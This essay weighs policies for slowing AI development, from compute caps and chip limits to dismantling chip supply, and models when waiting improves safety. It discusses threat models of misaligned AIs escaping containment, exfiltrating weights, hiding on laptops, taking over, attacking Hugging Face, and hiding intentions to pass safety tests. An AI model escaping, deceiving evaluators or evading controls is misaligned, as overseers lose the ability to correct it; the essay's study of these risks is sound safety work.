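The AI Futures Project has played about ten tabletop exercises that began with something like Plan A. These went better on average than its other exercises, but roughly two ended badly in similar ways. In one, governments limited compute for AI development without making research public, and alignment work progressed slowly. A new American administration then lifted the limits, AI advanced rapidly, and misaligned AIs took over. The exercises are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but they suggest that a change of leader could end a slowdown even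 if nobody secretly cheats.

### Limiting chips first

Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories while AI improves slowly through better software. If that deal failed, developers would have no stockpile of new chips to use. There would also be less temptation to break the deal, so it might last longer. Kokotajlo calls the arrangement a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it.

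Holding back chips gives up some of the safety advantages of larger models. Davidson accepts that running huge models with readable chains of thought is probably safer than building small models that reason in neuralese. But he thinks people will eventually have to learn to align the small models anyway, and could do so with help from the AIs they already have. This is risky because those AIs would be less capable than the ones Plan A could provide.

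Readers of Forethought's post also objected that software progress is hard to predict. Someone could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and capability would jump before regulators understood what had changed. One reader doubted that the United States and China could agree on which research was acceptable.

Plan A faces the second difficulty too, since it asks governments to decide which algorithms companies may use. In an online discussion, a critic imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training method. In this scenario, regulators take months to notice that the method makes models harder to trust, and by then European and American companies have copied it. The critic doubted that governments could slow progress by more than a factor of two by regulating algorithms, and trusted them more to control chips and factories, which they can count.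 If the critic is right, Plan A could lead to both the accumulated chips and faster algorithmic progress than intended.

### What could a hidden project do?

A ban on new chips does little to stop people from passing on algorithms. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the AI Futures Project, gives rough estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak to secret projects. If companies published their research, about 67% would leak. If they kept researchers behind a security barrier and released only edited reports, 47% would still leak, because people can memorise algorithms. Keeping researchers and auditors permanently on site might reduce the share to 14%, but outsiders could then barely oversee the work. The authors, who say they are not security experts, conclude that the best protection is to avoid developing new algorithms.

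The leaks matter because inspectors would not find every chip. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% equals about 260,000 H100s, based on Stanford's figure for world compute. If an AI needs 72 H100s, the untraced chips could run about 3,500 copies of it, or about 260,000 once better algorithms let it fit on one chip.

The leak estimates also allow a rough comparison of how much a secret project could do by 2040. Suppose that over a decade algorithms become about 1,000 times as efficient under Davidson's approach, doubling each year, but only 10 times as efficient under Plan A. If 67% of the tenfold increases leak under Davidson's approach, the secret project's algorithms become 1,000^0.67, or about 100, times as efficient. With 1.5% of the world's 2030 chips, the project could do about 1.5 times as much as all those chips could have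 done with 2030 algorithms. With the tightest security, its algorithms would become only 2.6 times as efficient, and it could do about 4% of what all the 2030 chips could have done with 2030 algorithms. Under Plan A, with open publication, it could do about 7%.

Davidson's approach therefore needs very good security to avoid making hidden projects much stronger. He proposes that companies favour algorithms that work only on large clusters, and design their software and chips together so that stolen software runs badly elsewhere. This would help, but some useful algorithms will also work on small clusters. A hidden project would still be hundreds of times weaker than all the legal projects combined, but it could have enough compute to build something dangerous.

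The effect of compute on research speed also matters here, but in the opposite direction. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take a year with all the world's 2030 compute. With 1.5% of that compute, it would take about 19 years if each tenfold cut in compute made research five times slower, eight years under the square-root rule, and only two and a half years using the *AI 2027* interview figure. So the more research depends on compute, the more dangerous a stock of legal chips is and the less dangerous a small hidden project is. Someone who accepts Davidson's largest numbers has a strong reason to limit chips, and less reason to fear that leaked algorithms will let a small project catch up.

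### Capping training or dismantling the factories

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose holding back both chips and algorithms. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover runs of that size. Governments would find existing chips, gather them into monitored data centres and track new ones, but people could keep using current AIs.

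A cap on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, then in about two and a half years a training run at the cap could match a run that uses 10²⁶ operations today. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines inspection, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. These methods are much less certain than counting chips. A hidden group that kept improving algorithms might eventually need so little hardware that the cap no longer constrained it.

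Kokotajlo objects to a complete halt mainly because it probably wouldn't last, and AI progress would then resume at full speed. He also thinks legal projects need to keep moving to stay ahead of secret ones. Nate Soares of MIRI has the opposite concern about Plan A. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* predicting that people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares could still imagine the plan producing warnings that persuaded world leaders to shut AI development down.

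A more drastic proposal, from an online discussion of Plan A, is to dismantle the supply chain that makes advanced chips. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the chip factories, the machines that print the finest circuits, and the equipment needed to build those machines. They would also disperse the teams with the expertise. Restarting AI development would then mean rebuilding an industry, so a broken agreement could not lead to a sudden rush. The proposal's supporter thought the effects outside AI would be manageable apart from a stock-market crash, but others expected that people would have to live without many of their computers.

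Leaked algorithms are a problem here as well. A participant who favoured Plan A imagined a secret project with 100,000 chips. It would gain little advantage in a world full of powerful legal AI, but after a shutdown it might be the only project making progress. If it made algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040, it could be only a few years from automating AI research. The shutdown's supporter replied that chips seem to wear out after about five years, and guessed that spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding the project. An AI built there would also have few robots or data centres to take over, and any attempt to build its own would be easy to see.

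### Fewer places to hide or a slower jump?

Under Plan A, there would be many more chips in the world for an escaped AI to use, but few would be unmonitored. The AI's size would also make it harder to smuggle out. The transparency supplement proposes limiting data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, copying a 500-gigabyte model like Kimi K2.6 would take about six days, and copying a model 100 times as large would take more than a year and a half. But an AI that took control of the data centre would have room for far more copies than one that did so in 2030. More countries would also have the machines to shelter it, and published research would make it easier for others to build something similar.

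Limiting chips leaves less room for copies of an AI inside data centres, but it makes small, unwatched computers more useful as algorithms improve. A cap on training would reduce the number of dangerous models available to steal or release, as long as the ban on research held. Dismantling the chip supply would do the most to deprive a rogue AI of machines. In about four of the AI Futures Project's hundred or so tabletop exercises, an escaped AI moved between collections of laptops while the authorities hunted for it. Kokotajlo thought it would find serious AI research very hard with so little compute, though he wasn't too confident of this because the AI would be the smartest mind on the planet.

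| Approach | Places for a copy to run | Other escape routes | Speed if the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Many more chips, mostly inspected; copies stay large | More states able to shelter an AI; published research helps imitators | Fastest, unless rivals destroy the new chips |
| Limit chips first | Few new chips, but each copy needs fewer | Leaked algorithms help hidden projects | Slower, because new chips take time to build |
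| MIRI's agreement | Chips in monitored sites | Fewer models to steal; reinvention if research continues | Depends on how many chips factories made during the halt |
| Dismantle chip supply | Fewer working chips each year | A hidden project could be the only one advancing | Slowest, because countries must rebuild the industry |

Davidson argues for limiting chips first, partly because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments found that new designs were too hard to align, they could allow more chip factories, but a government whose economy had grown around new chips would be very reluctant to destroy them. Kokotajlo also appeals to reversibility but argues for limiting algorithms first, since nobody can take back a published algorithm. Both are right that the growth they want to limit first would be hard to undo. Davidson's order seems safer if companies can keep their algorithms secret,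 but the supplement's leak estimates suggest that secrecy would require security measures few researchers would accept.

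## What does waiting do for containment?

Limiting chips or algorithms delays powerful AI. The delay helps containment only if safeguards improve faster than the ways around them. In that time, engineers can repair software that an AI might break into, and governments can pass laws and train inspectors. But computers also get cheaper and methods spread, so more groups become able to build the same AI.

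### Repairing the software an AI would attack

An AI that escapes over a network will often do so through a mistake in an ordinary program. For example, a program that opens pictures might copy a file into memory without checking its length, and an AI could then use a specially made file to take control of the computer. Programmers look for such mistakes by running the program on huge numbers of odd inputs, a method called fuzz testing. This finds many mistakes but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can show this for a given kind of input, because it is a mathematical proof that no such input makes the program misbehave. It used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

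AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. Martin Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains why people can rely on a proof even if they don't trust the AI that wrote it. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step is invalid, and the AI then has to try again. A developer could therefore give this work to a model it suspects of bad intentions, as long as people check that the proved statement is the one they need.

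The proofs cover only 239 places where test programs call the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of one type of chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the code will not crash or misuse memory. But a program that never crashes can still give a password to the wrong person, and proofs about code cannot stop an AI from persuading an employee to help it.

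Verifying only part of the software also helps less than one might expect. If a data centre depends on 1,000 pieces of software, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that would let an AI out, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Verifying half of the software reduces this to 39%, and verifying nine tenths reduces it to 10%. The second half of the work removes more of the risk than the first, which is a reason to want more time before a powerful AI starts looking for the remaining flaws.

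But stopping AI development in 2022 would have prevented these proofs, because the AI that wrote them didn't exist yet. The same skills also help attackers, and Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. So hardening supports delaying the next, more powerful models while engineers use current ones for defence, much more than it supports an early halt to all AI.

Tools for inspecting what AI developers do also take time to develop. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommended that the government work with industry on ways to verify what companies do with their chips, including a fully verifiable data centre. It also called for at least $84 million a year for the government's centre for AI standards. If a government had to contain a powerful AI before it had these verification tools, it would depend heavily on what the developer chose to tell it.

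### Models that are already hard to contain

Early AI systems may still be hard to contain. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for Axios, Madison Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others say the companies should stop training new models.

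These sources are anonymous, and the report gives no test results that outsiders could check. Failing a containment test also falls far short of escaping permanently. But the sources know the models better than almost anyone else, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If the sources are right, scarce chips have not made these systems easy to contain, since the models already run on their developers' own clusters.

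The report is also a problem for supporters of waiting. Safety researchers have had several years since ChatGPT, and their methods have apparently fallen behind AI capabilities. Waiting is safer only if something slows capabilities progress or speeds up safety work in the meantime.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company also said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company disputed the employees' account in its reply. Anthropic's point about internal models seems right, because keeping a model in-house removes the danger of deliberate release but not of a rogue deployment inside the company.

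### More groups able to build the same AI

The main drawback of waiting is that powerful AI gets cheaper to build. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese shares the concern in Bostrom's 2014 book that cheap hardware would help small projects, and adds that these projects might not be able to afford safety staff. With more competitors, the race would also be more intense and agreements harder to reach. In the worst case he considers, anyone could build powerful AI on a personal computer.

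Suppose an AI costs $10 billion to train in 2028. If algorithms keep getting about six times as efficient each year, training an equally capable one would cost less than $8 million in 2032, even with no improvement in chips. The number of organisations that could afford to train it would rise from a few companies and governments to thousands.

The number of developers matters because containment can fail through the least careful of them. If each has a 2% chance of letting a dangerous system loose, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty.

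Building the AI in 2028 would give the first developers four years to find security flaws, track chips and prepare for imitators, though others could still copy it in 2032. If nobody builds the AI until 2032, the first version and the cheap copies could arrive almost together. The head start is useful only if the first developers can control their AI well enough to use it for defence.

McAleese considers a middle course, in which large companies buy enough hardware to be sure of building superintelligence before small groups can. He worries that this would leave less time for safety research, and prefers slowing hardware progress. That would keep the number of capable developers low without making superintelligence arrive sooner, although chip manufacturers have strong incentives not to cooperate.

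### Does practice with weaker AI protect people?

Another argument against delay is that people defend themselves better when they already use advanced technology. In an online discussion that predates GPT-5, one participant imagined aliens arriving at an unknown date. He thought people could better resist them if everyone had access to GPT-5, and that the same was true of resisting an AGI. If a world instead banned modern technology for several thousand years and a small group then secretly built an AGI, he thought the inhabitants would have no idea how to respond.

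A second participant tried to quantify the benefit. If robots did 90% of the work of making more robots, the same human labour could produce ten times as many, and people could then have ten times as much monitoring and military equipment to deal with a rogue AI. An opponent replied that those machines would be targets for an AGI, which could hijack billions of connected devices in an advanced world but would be one clever computer with little to take over in a technologically backward one.

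Widespread weak AI both strengthens defenders and creates more for attackers to take over, and which effect is larger depends on security. A robot factory helps defenders if they can keep control of it, but one with an unpatched flaw can be used by whoever breaks in first. Widespread weak AI therefore protects people much better if engineers have time to secure it.

The argument mostly supports a long interval between useful AI and very powerful AI, not building very powerful AI soon. A country that used models like today's for ten years before building anything much stronger would have more practice than one that went from chatbots to superintelligence in two years. It also counts against banning all AI and against developing powerful systems in secret. Keeping every strong model inside the company that built it is a problem too, because outsiders would get no practice with it.

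### When another year is worth it

A simple model shows when the benefits of waiting exceed the costs. Let P(t) be the probability that building the AI at time t ends in a catastrophic failure of containment. Let m be the background hazard, the chance per year of some other catastrophe while people wait. The chance of getting through both the wait and the arrival of the AI is

S(t) = e^(−mt) × [1 − P(t)].

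Waiting raises this chance as long as its rate of change is positive. Differentiating gives the condition

fall in P per year > m × (1 − P).

The left side is the safety gained by waiting a little longer. The right side is the danger of some other catastrophe during that time, multiplied by 1 − P because people would lose only the futures in which the AI would have gone well.

Safety work reduces the risk P at a rate a, and wider escape routes raise it at a rate b, so P falls at a rate of (a − b) × P per year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 0.2, m is 0.01 and a is 0.3. Safety work alone would then cut P by about a quarter in a year.

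| Rate at which escape routes raise the risk (b) | Safety gained per year | Danger of waiting per year | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.008 | 0.008 | No difference |
| 0.28 | 0.004 | 0.008 | No |

In the top row, people should wait about seven years if the rates stay the same. By then P has fallen to just under 5%, and the benefit of another year of safety work would be smaller than the loss from another year of delay. In the bottom row, safety work is still reducing the risk, but too slowly to justify waiting.

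Nobody has measured b. Chip sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms have been getting about six times as efficient, so the number of copies of a given AI that the world's chips could run grows roughly 15-fold a year. The risk cannot grow nearly that fast, because one copy on a good server may already be dangerous. If every tenfold increase in the number of possible copies raised the risk by a tenth, b would be about 0.11. If it raised the risk by a quarter, b would be 0.26, the break-even point in the table. Whether waiting helps could therefore depend on how much an escaped AI gains from extra hardware, which is poorly understood.

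The value of m is a little easier to guess. McAleese uses figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together carry about a 0.003% chance per year of an existential catastrophe, one that wrecks humanity's long-term future. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies carry a much higher risk, about 8% over the century. If we spread that risk evenly over the century, which McAleese doesn't do, m comes to about 0.09% a year.

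He guesses that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe if someone had built it in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by one percentage point. By those numbers, waiting a year removes more than 20 times as much risk as it adds. But he leaves b out of that calculation, even though he expects cheap hardware to raise the risk. He also warns that the danger from other technologies might not be spread evenly, and that AI could help people survive them.

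The hazard m also has to include the chance that someone else causes an AI catastrophe first. Suppose one company waits while its rivals do not, and this adds five percentage points a year to the background hazard. In the top row, the danger of waiting rises to 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048, which is more than the 0.04 gained. A delay that would be worthwhile if everyone agreed to it can therefore be harmful if one careful developer does it alone.

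### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well and cured ageing, they might live about 1,400 years. A person who wanted only the longest expected life would therefore accept a risk of death x as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97%.

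If safety research is making AI less dangerous, it can still be better to wait. The best delay in his basic model is

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If p₀ is 50% and the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives 9.4 years. The table shows other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

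| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research achieves very little, because there is no point in waiting for it, or when it works very quickly. It is longest between these extremes. Giving less weight to years further in the future usually lengthens the delay. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

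Bostrom then divides the wait into two parts, before and after developers have an AGI that is ready to deploy. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is ready, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. Those 16 months cut the risk almost in half, about as much as six years of research at the earlier rate.

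In this scenario, the best pause after AGI arrives is about four months if the starting risk is 20%, 16 months if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%. If developers could also choose when to reach AGI, the best plan at a 20% starting risk would be to build it immediately and then wait 16 months.

His answer depends on counting the life expectancy of people now alive. He leaves future generations for later work, and his model doesn't measure containment. In the basic model, with risk falling 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance of catastrophe is still about 19%. If the only aim is to avoid a global catastrophe, deaths from old age no longer count against waiting. Replacing his 2.5% yearly death rate with a background hazard of 0.1% lengthens the delay to about 38 years and lowers the risk at launch to about 1%. That assumes safety research can keep up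 its pace for nearly four decades and that escape routes do not widen.

The pause also relies on containment. In the model, catastrophe happens only when developers launch the AI, so researchers can study a finished AGI for months without it escaping. If the people who spoke to Mills are right, it is far from certain that the AGI would stay contained. Under the waiting rule, with a 20% risk at launch and safety improving at 70% a year, researchers gain from the pause as long as the chance of an escape is below about 2.5% a month. If safety improves at only 25% a year, the limit is about 0.4% a month. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous after AGI arrives. If ordinary death rates doubled at that point, the best pause at an 80% starting risk would fall from three years to 16 months.

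He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. A ban could drive the work underground or into countries that take less care, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. The overhang from a long pause could set off a rush. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models run on consumer hardware, which he thinks would make them "ungovernable". For these reasons he doesn't recommend any particular policy. He finds a pause more attractive if the leading developer gives up part of its own lead, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months.

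### Waiting together

A company with a three-month lead can wait three months before its rivals catch up, so longer delays need cooperation. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, argues that cooperation may be easier than people assume. He thinks AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

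In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose that a world your country leads is worth 1, a world the rival leads is worth 0.5, and a shared one is worth 0.75, and that each side is equally likely to win a race. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives your country's scores.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
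|---|---|---|
| Your country goes slowly | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Your country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A country does best to go slowly if its rival does, and to rush if its rival rushes, so distrust can cause a race that neither side wants. But if the country's leaders think a world led by the rival is almost as bad as extinction, they do better by rushing whatever the rival does. This holds if they value that world at less than about a ninth of a world they lead, and a shared world at halfway between the two. Carlsmith adds that leaders who don't believe in the danger would rush anyway.

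He supports building the ability to slow down, and thinks a wiser civilisation would use it a lot. But he accepts that the downsides of the available options can outweigh their benefits, even while a significant risk of misaligned AI remains. His main worries are that an international agreement could concentrate power in too few hands, and that a badly judged slowdown could let authoritarian governments gain ground. It seems right to judge a proposed delay by the form it could actually take. A perfect global pause might easily pass the waiting rule, but the version governments could agree on might have too many loopholes to pass.

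### Waiting for a warning sign

IFP proposes slowing down only after AI companies cross a defined threshold. Governments and experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, policy would encourage them to move chips and staff into applications, safety research or protecting society from new AI capabilities. IFP does not want this to slow innovation overall, and says AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

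Its report also sets tests for what governments should do now. Policies should target only serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the feared acceleration never comes. They should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

A conditional slowdown avoids much of the loss from a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. Governments would wait only once they had evidence that P in the waiting rule was high. How well this works depends on the evidence. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which an AI with a risk r fails each test with probability r. An AI whose risk stayed at 20% would pass three tests in a row about half the time, while one with an 80% risk would do so less than 1% of the time. Such tests catch the riskiest systems but miss many others that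 are still very dangerous.

Even these crude tests help in his model. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, developers pause for 1.5 years if they don't know how dangerous their AI is, then launch it with an average risk of 15.1%. If they can test it and respond to the results, they wait three years on average and launch with a risk of 11.5%. In some other scenarios, the tests let them launch sooner. But an AI that hides its intentions could pass more often than its true risk warrants, and developers would then launch it too soon.

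The threshold also has to come early enough to leave time for a response, because once AI progress has sped up, a few months could bring a year's worth of ordinary progress. IFP asks how long policymakers would have but does not give a figure. In the cases IFP worries about most, a jump as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking could happen every week or even every day, and a government that started preparing only after the threshold would almost certainly be too late.
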